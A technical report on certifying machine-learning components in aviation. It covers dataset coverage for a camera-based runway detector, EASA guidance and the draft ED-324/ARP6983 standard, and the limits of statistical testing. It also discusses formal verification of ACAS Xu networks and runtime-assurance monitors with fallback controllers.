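The safety assessment sets the performance target. For the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the assessment led to DAL C and a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, or one in 10,000.

The ODD then determines what the data must contain. Cappi and colleagues derive requirements that the data come from suitable sources and be accurate, complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in realistic proportions. Specifying the range of conditions is not enough to ensure representativeness, since Toulouse and Montreal could have the same weather limits but very different winters.

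Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in 1,000 is into a low sun over a wet runway, a representative set of 100,000 images would contain only 100 such cases. Adding several thousand more would help the model learn the condition but make it far more common in the data than in real flights. A sensible compromise is to include extra rare cases in training and report test results for each condition separately, so that a good overall score doesn't hide poor performance in a rare condition.

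EASA also wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the ODD into multidimensional cells called hypercubes. The developer can then check how much data each cell contains and whether the model behaves steadily there.

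Dividing six parameters for the aircraft's position and attitude into ten intervals each produces a million cells. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images, but many show the same view rendered by different software. Its plan of 30 views for each of about 980 runways gives at most 29,400 distinct views, enough to fill 3% of the cells. Five intervals per parameter would give only 15,625 cells, but about 15% would still be empty if the views were scattered at random. Adding visibility and sun elevation to the ten-interval grid would raise the total to 100 million cells. A claim of complete coverage therefore depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the ODD, which the developer has to justify.

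### Collecting and labelling images

Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with usable satellite imagery. They rendered approaches with three satellite-image services and two flight simulators. Real footage would be more convincing, but few open datasets of it exist, and software can generate thousands of views whose camera positions are known exactly.

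Each image needs a label that marks the runway. The team had a worldwide database of runway corners, but its coordinates were often several metres off, and the same coordinates could fall in slightly different places in each rendering tool. They therefore photographed each runway end from above in every tool, marked the threshold stripes by hand on 500 images, and trained a second network to find the stripes in the rest. They used the stripes to calculate corrected corner positions for each tool. They could then label all the images from one source automatically in a few minutes.

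This saves a lot of work, but it makes the labels depend on another learned model. If that model systematically misplaced the corners of one kind of runway, the detector would learn the error, and testing would miss it because the test labels would contain the same error. For a certified product, EASA's approach to software tools would require either an independent check of the labels or qualification of the labelling tool.

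Cleaning the data can also introduce gaps. In this case it removed about a quarter of the planned images. Some had camera positions inside a hill, a case the detector doesn't need to handle. Others had missing or badly degraded runway markings. These may be rendering faults in the satellite image, but real paint also wears off, so a developer who discards every such image should either show that the detector copes with worn markings or exclude them from the ODD.

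### How a gap in the data becomes a hazard

Suppose the sample ODD allows the sun to be as low as 5 degrees, but the developer rendered every training image at mid-morning. An aircraft approaches a wet runway facing a low sun. Glare makes the runway uniformly bright and hides its markings, while the rougher surface of a parallel taxiway stays dark and sharply outlined. The network draws its box around the taxiway. The next stage finds four corners there, and the system uses them to calculate a precise position relative to the taxiway instead of the runway. The guidance then steers the aircraft towards the taxiway.

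Testing might not reveal this problem. Suppose one approach in 1,000 has this combination of sun and water, and the detector fails on one in five of those. On all other approaches it fails once in 20,000. A test with only mid-morning images would measure one failure in 20,000, which is better than the target of one in 10,000, but the true rate would be about one in 4,000.

Checking the data against the ODD would show whether it includes low-sun images, while adding more mid-morning images would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. If there are no low-sun images, the developer can collect some or raise the ODD's minimum sun elevation. Raising the limit requires some way for the crew or a monitor to recognise when the sun is too low.

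### Training and independent verification

The developer divides the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for the final assessment. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* describes choosing a version from around the 50,000th training step. If the developer used the test set to make that choice, part of the chosen version's test score might be due to luck.

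The developer also records the data, settings and software used to produce each version. The detector project ran its training software in deterministic mode, which makes repeated runs give the same result. Although nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, the records let an auditor trace a delivered model to the exact data and training run that produced it. Investigators can start from these records when the model misidentifies a runway.

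*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns against splitting the images into training and test sets at random, because pictures of the same runway are very similar. A detector could then do well by memorising the fields and roads around each airport. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this by putting about half their airports in the training set and keeping the rest for testing.

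*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* uses a different training approach, called healthy overfitting. About 80% of its development data comes from the airports where the aircraft will operate, including alternates for diversions. The rest comes from other airports, to help the model generalise. This suits an operator with a fixed network, since performance at airports it never visits matters less. But the test should then use new landing approaches to runways at the operator's airports, in different light and seasons, and the approval should not automatically extend to an airport added later. A product sold to any private pilot needs evidence from runways not used in training.

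EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data, which is hard to provide for large networks. A network is easier to verify when a correct answer already exists for every input. Werner and colleagues apply their method to collision-avoidance software in which a network compresses a large table of precalculated advice. The developer can compare the network's output with the table and correct the differences. This comparison isn't possible for the runway camera because no table of all possible images exists.

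### Verification on the aircraft's computer

Developers train a model on powerful computers, but it has to run on certified hardware with limited memory and power. To make it fit, they may store its parameters with fewer digits. Suppose a detector reports a runway only when its confidence is at least 0.50. Rounding the parameters could lower a score from 0.51 to 0.49, and the detector would no longer report the runway. Processing time also matters, because if the aircraft is moving at 70 metres per second, an extra half-second makes the reported position 35 metres out of date.

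EASA therefore requires developers to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking the software and hardware separately cannot show this, so the developer has to test the model again within the larger system. After any later change to the computer, the developer must analyse which evidence to produce again.

The choice of processor can be an obstacle. Neural networks commonly run on graphics processors, which manufacturers did not design for aviation's hardware rules. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) added an appendix on whether these chips could comply with those rules and what the obstacles are.

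### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's guidance says what developers should demonstrate but leaves the methods largely to them. In a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods for doing so. EASA's *MLEAP*, the executive summary from May 2024, describes three applications:

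- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of 10% word errors across accents and noise levels
- finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a neural network

The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data is complete and representative, but no tool could isolate even some of them. The methods worked reasonably well on tables and images, giving useful clues that experts then had to interpret, but those tried on speech data gave no helpful results. The team recommends using the ODD to plan the data, then using the trained model's errors to improve the data. For the runway detector, a cluster of failures at sunset would reveal a gap in the data that the original plan missed.

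The generalisation results were also mixed. For moderately sized networks, some methods gave precise limits on the difference between test performance and performance on new data. For deep networks, the kind usually used for images, the limits were inconclusive. Two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu model did not clearly improve generalisation.

The team also found that standard accuracy measures leave out much of what an operator needs to know. A damage detector with 95% accuracy might miss a few small dents of every kind, or it might miss nearly all lightning-strike damage. An inspector could plan around the second pattern only if someone told her about it, because the average is the same in both cases.

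Robustness tests fall into three groups. Statistical tests measure performance on disturbed or unusual inputs but need a lot of suitable data. Mathematical proofs give stronger guarantees, but mostly for small regions around particular inputs. Field trials and expert reviews are practical but provide less confidence, so the team would consider relying on them for low-criticality uses. The team recommends combining all three.

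MLEAP's main practical result is a development procedure with checks at each stage and instructions to return to the data when results fall short. It did not produce a score above which a dataset or model is good enough. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, early findings went into Concept Paper Issue 02, and the rest will support the agency's rulemaking. For now, approval will depend partly on expert judgement about whether the developer looked hard enough for gaps.

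### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

A common standard would tell developers more precisely what to submit. In 2019, EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee to write one. The standard will have two names, ED-324 and ARP6983.

The standard centres on the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines this as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, assured as one unit. In the landing system, it would include the software that resizes the camera image as well as the network that draws the box, because a resizing fault could shift the runway's position in the image even if the network worked perfectly.

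*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) outlines the planned workflow, which closely follows the W. Developers derive the constituent's ODD from the system's, then build the dataset and the model. They then write a detailed description of the model, which engineers use to implement it on the target hardware. The standard sets objectives for these stages, covering requirements, data, model design, validation, verification and implementation. The objectives vary with how a failure would affect safety.

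The August 2025 draft limits the first issue of the standard to models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The highest assurance levels it covers are DAL C for aircraft and, on two scales for ground systems, AL 3 and SWAL 2. If the safety assessment requires a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors.

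A runway detector could fit within these limits if it supports a pilot who can see the runway and has other guidance. It would not fit if it were the only source of position for an automatic landing in fog, where an error could destroy the aircraft. Cappi and colleagues justify their research partly by a future in which a single pilot might not manage every task during landing. That pilot would also have less time to notice a wrong position, so the severity of an error could easily exceed the DAL C limit.

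The controllers' conflict-resolution adviser learned offline from recorded instructions, so it could qualify if its safety assessment requires SWAL 2 or less. The draft is slightly more permissive here than EASA was in 2024, when EASA accepted only levels below SWAL 2. A version trained by reinforcement learning would have to wait for the second issue.

Leaving out human factors affects trust more. A developer could meet every objective in the draft without giving the controller a way to recognise the traffic situations the adviser handles badly. In Europe, EASA's human-factors requirements would still apply. The committee is preparing a companion report, ER-43, on human-factors concerns in developing safety-related AI. Its human-factors group planned to collect use cases, identify concerns and examine how assurance could address them, so developers may have to wait longer for detailed objectives.

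Both regulators have reservations about the standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's rulemaking. The FAA objects that it concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model, and wants evidence such as the model's expected error, the confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA's objection is reasonable, because a team can document every step carefully and still produce a poor detector. But a regulator also needs evidence about the development process, because a review of the data might catch a condition that nobody included in the tests, as in the low-sun example.

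The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. ER-43 has the same status and target date. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

### What regulators have approved so far

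The FAA has given the clearest approval for a learned cockpit function, though it approved a method for showing compliance rather than a finished product. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how Collins could show compliance. The function is at design assurance level (DAL) D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and the required rigour was not reduced on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system.

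In Europe, the dates given in several forecasts have passed without a publicly confirmed approval. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected certification of its camera-based traffic detector by early 2025. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported that the company was working with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne to fit its systems to existing light aircraft and helicopters. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal EASA approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA summarised its AI work for other regulators in September 2026, it named no certified function. An approval may have gone unannounced, but the forecasts are not evidence that these products were certified on schedule.

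In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reported that EASA had approved a runway-overrun alert for Embraer's E2 jets. Dubois had expected this type of product to be among the first AI certifications, but the report is not evidence of an AI approval. Embraer's system continually compares the remaining runway with the distance needed to stop, using speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition. Conventional software can do that, and the article does not mention machine learning.

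More ambitious cockpit systems are still at the demonstration stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition in September. One of them, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what they are unsure about. Its developer says that the pilot still makes the decision, but a poor comparison of diversion airports during an emergency could do much more harm than a poor choice of cruising altitude, which usually wastes some fuel. The Collins project gives regulators experience with the paperwork for learned models, but little evidence about how such models perform when lives depend on them.

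## How far testing and mathematical proof can go

A developer with a finished model can run it on many cases and count the failures, or use mathematics to prove that a particular failure cannot happen. Testing can support a claim that the model meets a moderate failure-rate target, but not the strictest targets for aircraft. A proof is possible only if someone can first describe the failure as precise conditions on numbers.

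### The rule of three

Suppose a runway detector fails on any given approach with probability p, and that approaches are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record of n approaches, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would have left only a 5% chance of such a record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A detector with a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches therefore needs 30,000 approaches without a failure. If it fails once during the test, it needs about 47,000 in total.

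Aircraft reliability targets are usually failure rates per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert p, the probability of failure on a single input, into an hourly rate. Software that processes K inputs an hour has a probability of failing within t hours of 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. The probability of running for t hours without failure is then about e^(−λt), which equals 0.05 when λ ≈ 3/t.

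| Target per hour | Failure condition | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

A developer could reach the first target by running the system on 100 aircraft for a year without letting it affect the flights, but could not reach the other two before approval. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that with 10,000 copies of a system that just met it running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

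Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. In their analysis, an assessor who has no prior view of the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the probability of it surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. An assessor with good reasons to expect reliable software can be more confident, but that confidence must then come mostly from those reasons. To end up with even odds of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000, the assessor must have more or less believed before the test that the software would run that long.

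The dispute is then over what could justify such a belief, and one candidate is a good development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a process has succeeded on all of n similar products, its chance of succeeding on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and learned models in aviation do not yet have ten successes. The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

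### Fixing failures and adding a second model

Software improves as developers fix the faults that cause failures in testing. But frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

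A fix can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern for a learned model, because retraining it on low-sun images may change every parameter, including those that made it work at noon. Strictly, the count of failure-free approaches restarts at zero after a fix.

Another idea is to install two models and raise an alarm when they disagree. If each fails once in 4,000 approaches and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 16 million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately developed programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the other is therefore more likely to fail too.

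In the earlier example, one approach in 1,000 had a low sun over a wet runway, and the detector failed on one in five of those, which accounted for most of its failures. Suppose a second detector has the same weakness, but chance alone decides which of these difficult approaches each one gets wrong. They then both fail on one in 25 of those approaches, or about one in 25,000 overall. That is a useful improvement on one in 4,000, but 640 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

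### Simulation and independent test cases

Simulation can greatly shorten testing when a system makes decisions slowly. Suppose the controllers' conflict-resolution adviser makes ten proposals an hour, and a computer can simulate and check one in a tenth of a second. A thousand computers could then check three billion hours' worth of proposals in about five weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing of slow systems can, in principle, demonstrate very low failure rates. Simulation helps much less with flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

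However, the result is a failure rate in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in 100,000 hours of real traffic, and the adviser always fails in it. The real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, however long the simulation runs. To claim 10⁻⁹ per hour, the developer would have to show that the simulator omits nothing dangerous that happens more than about once in a billion hours. Checking that would take records of roughly a billion hours of real traffic, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

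The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent, and test cases rarely are. Neighbouring images from a landing approach are almost identical, so if glare makes the detector fail on one, it will probably fail on the next hundred. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 80 seconds to cover the detector's range, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway. A camera taking 30 images a second would record about 2,450 in that time, so thirteen approaches would supply more than 30,000. If they were independent, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. Counted as 13 trials, the same evidence only rules out failure rates above about one in five.

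Whole approaches can also be related if they share a runway, an afternoon's weather or a dirty lens. A cautious developer would count cases that are likely to fail together as one trial. Approaches the team has already used to correct the model do not count as new trials.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a way to estimate performance on new data from the training data itself. EASA and Daedalean examined these generalisation bounds in their joint studies on neural networks, known as CoDANN. One of the simplest states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

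R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R(f) is the model's error rate on new data, R̂(f) is its error rate on n training examples, and |H| is the number of different models that training could have produced.

For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks a model because it does well on those examples, so the bound must allow for any of the |H| candidates doing well by luck, which multiplies it by |H|. Setting the new bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(|H|/δ) / (2n)).

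The problem is the size of |H|. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the square root is 10.5. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate on new images is at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error rate, which is true of any model. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

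A separate test set avoids this penalty because the developer fixes the model before seeing the test images, so |H| is effectively 1. With 100,000 independent test images and δ at 5%, the square root is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the model makes no errors, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.003%.

Researchers have tried to tighten the bounds by replacing |H| with finer measures of a network's complexity, such as the size of its weights. EASA's MLEAP project, which found the bounds for deep networks inconclusive, warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the better score could therefore get the one that does worse on new data. These bounds also assume that new cases come from the same mix of conditions as the training data, so a bound calculated from mid-morning images would not cover images taken when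 the sun is low.

### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a stated range, including those that nobody has tested. The standard example in aviation is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified avionics have limited memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

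Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the two aircraft's speeds. It then scores five options: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

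Engineers can compare a network with the table at every entry, but the network also produces outputs for values between the entries. Engineers previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those tests had produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as two per million encounters, by the rule of three.

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never gives "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the drone. They define that situation with limits on the inputs:

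- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, which makes it almost opposite
- the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

The required output is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Proving the property does not show that the drone would avoid a collision. With these numbers, the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second apart. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by only three degrees in that time. The property is still a sensible check that the network doesn't call an obvious danger safe.

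### How a solver looks for a counterexample

To verify the property, a solver looks for an input within the limits that breaks it by giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The solver either finds one, which gives engineers a specific case to examine, or shows that none exists, which means the property holds.

The networks are built from simple units called ReLUs, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were passing their inputs through, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method handles well. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

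Reluplex avoids trying most of them by starting with a guess that breaks some of the rules and repairing it step by step. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input x feeds two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is y = a + b. Suppose someone claims that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver looks for a counterexample as follows:

1. It starts with every value at 0. A counterexample needs y to be at least 0.5, so it sets y to 0.5.
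2. Since y = a + b, it raises a to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises the unit's input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output stays at 0.

Every rule now holds, and x = 0.5 disproves the claim. The solver never had to consider a unit's two states separately. In larger networks, it did this only after repairing a unit five times. It also tracked the range of values each unit could take, and these ranges often settled the remaining units once it had considered both states of about a tenth of them.

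In 2017, Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which the property applied, taking a total of just under eight hours. It ran out of time on some other properties. For one network, it found an input where the advice was inconsistent with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulation, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the fault was in the specification. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice.

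### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest, although *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies its approach to networks that process images. Most leading tools instead calculate ranges that the values in a network are guaranteed to stay within. In the tiny network, if x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the calculated upper limit for y is 2. That limit is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. But if the tool splits the inputs at zero, one of the two units is always 0 in each half, so the limit falls to 1 and the proof succeeds. Modern verifiers do this on graphics processors, with tighter ranges and many thousands of splits.

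An annual competition tracks their progress. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It won again in 2026, and the table shows some of its results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

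| Network | Parameters | Typical question | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Does the advice stay within stated rules? | All 186 settled: 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Collins Aerospace predictor of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Does the estimate respond sensibly to changed sensor readings? | All 62 settled: 45 proved, 17 disproved |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | Can small changes to chosen pixels alter the answer? | All 18 proved |
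| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | Can changing every pixel by up to 1/255 alter the answer? | 123 of 200 proved |

Two other tools also settled every ACAS Xu question within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex failed to settle some of them after hours of work.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The much smaller transformers were harder than VGGNet16, partly because their operations are more complicated and partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had removed the easy cases. The most relevant result for runway detection is that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties for a simplified object detector. That detector's input images measured 52 by 52 pixels, while those in the LARD 2.0 runway dataset are 1,024 pixels wide.

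Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier that was right on 84% of ordinary test images and provably stayed right under small disturbances on 66%. A version trained to withstand disturbances four times as large was right on only 57% of ordinary images, which would be a poor trade-off for a runway detector.

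### Where proofs stop

A proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. In 2026, the competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, and one from the winner. ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties but made ten errors elsewhere. The transformer benchmark was badly suited to exposing false proofs because the α,β-CROWN team had left out most cases with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the main track, although its developers had built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. Under EASA's approach to software tools, a regulator could hardly accept Vibecheck's output on that record alone. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

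Rounding is another weakness, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers but computers round. Suppose a solver proves that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.00001 more than the best turn. Rounding errors of 0.00002 on the drone's computer could reverse the order and produce the forbidden advice. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex itself but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. The competition had a similar problem with counterexamples, because its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance under which one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both could count as correct. A developer can protect against rounding errors by proving the property with a margin larger than the worst possible error on the aircraft's computer.

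A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down. The head-on property doesn't apply to an intruder 2,000 feet away, and it assumes the sensors report the distance correctly. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

This limitation is most serious for cameras. Five numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, but nobody knows how to express "this image contains a runway" as limits on a million pixel values. Verifiers therefore usually start with an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't change the network's answer. A change of 1/255 is one step in a pixel's brightness. Low sun on a wet runway can change thousands of pixels by a hundred steps or more, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

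One way around this is to attach an image generator to the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Researchers can then state a property in terms of those four numbers, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions of this kind. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce glare, the proof doesn't cover glare, just as tests in a simulator without glare wouldn't.

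### Matching the evidence to the claim

Testing works well for the claims that controllers most need when deciding how much to trust a system. Suppose a developer tests the conflict-resolution adviser on 1,000 independent conflicts, 100 of them near storms. If 98% of its proposals are sound in clear weather and 80% near storms, the test would measure the first figure to within about one percentage point and the second to within about eight. That is easily precise enough to justify warning controllers to check proposals more carefully near storms. Testing can also support the claim that a runway detector meets a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches, provided the test approaches represent real conditions.

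Mathematical proof suits networks such as those in ACAS Xu, which take a few measurable inputs and must never give certain advice. For a camera system, proof can support the narrower claim that sensor noise of a certain size will not change the answer on particular images. For large networks, generalisation bounds currently add little to a good test set.

None of these methods can show that a camera network by itself fails less than once in ten million hours, let alone a billion. Combining them helps, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a long failure-free test of a product from a successful process improves confidence only modestly. If an aircraft needs such a low failure rate, the rest of the system has to provide it, for example through a runtime monitor that rejects bad output. The developer then has to show that the monitor doesn't fail on the same low-sun approaches as the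 network.

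## Detecting when the system is outside its competence

A neural network that mislocates the runway in camera images once in 4,000 approaches can still be part of a safe landing system if another component detects the error and takes over in time. In this design, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the action the AI proposes, and a fallback takes control if the check fails. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and the fallback, which are much simpler than the network.

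Runtime assurance predates the current interest in AI. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, well-verified controller backs up a better-performing one that nobody can fully verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers such as neural networks.

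### The ASTM F3269 architecture

The standards organisation ASTM International sets out the architecture in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM wrote it for drones but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. The architecture has five parts:

- The complex function is the component that nobody has assured by the usual methods, such as a neural network.
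- The input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and inconsistencies.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- The recovery function is a verified alternative, such as a simple autopilot or a stop command.
- The switch passes on the output of whichever function the monitor selects.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the network's task requires DAL A, the other four parts must also meet DAL A. The complex function can be a person. ASTM gives the example of the automatic ground-collision system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the complex function and an autopilot takes over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

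The designer sets two limits. The outer limit is the edge of safe behaviour, and the whole system has failed if it crosses it. The inner limit triggers the recovery function and must leave enough room for the recovery to work. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within two metres of the centreline, the limit in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), and is moving at 10 metres per second, 3 degrees off course. If the monitor takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the aircraft at 2.5 metres per second squared, it will roll another 25 metres and drift 1.3 metres sideways. The monitor must therefore act by the time the aircraft is 0.7 metres off the centreline. At half the speed, the aircraft would drift only 0.4 metres, so the monitor could wait until it was 1.6 metres off.

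Runtime assurance protects the aircraft only in conditions where both the monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and requires designers to keep operations inside them. Stopping, for example, is a recovery function that works during taxiing but not in flight. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller of a simulated drone keeps an escape path available as it flies, so that it can abandon a landing and fly into open space. Those simulations assumed that the monitor never made a mistake.

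Some systems adjust the AI's command just enough to keep it safe, instead of switching to a fallback. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method, called control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16 research jet.

### Monitoring an AI that steers a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and guide its steering. The team deliberately trained the network only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe despite the badly trained network.

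Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional methods. One used satellite navigation, another used traditional edge detection to find the centreline in camera images, and the third used inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The system used the satellite estimate when it was available, then the camera estimate, and the inertial estimate only if the other two were unavailable. When the aircraft was too far from the centreline, or soon would be, the system commanded it to slow down or halt. Slowing gave the network time to improve its estimate and avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

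*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports similar results with a different monitor. The network alone steered the aircraft off the runway, while the monitored system slowed the aircraft whenever it detected a failure. The extra software reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 updates a second. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing, in a project with EASA, has demonstrated an experimental machine-learning taxi system on a real Cessna Caravan.

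Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because satellite navigation provides the same information as the camera. But if a network is used to detect people on a landing pad, no simple conventional program can check whether it has missed one. The monitor then has to rely on indirect signs that the network may be wrong.

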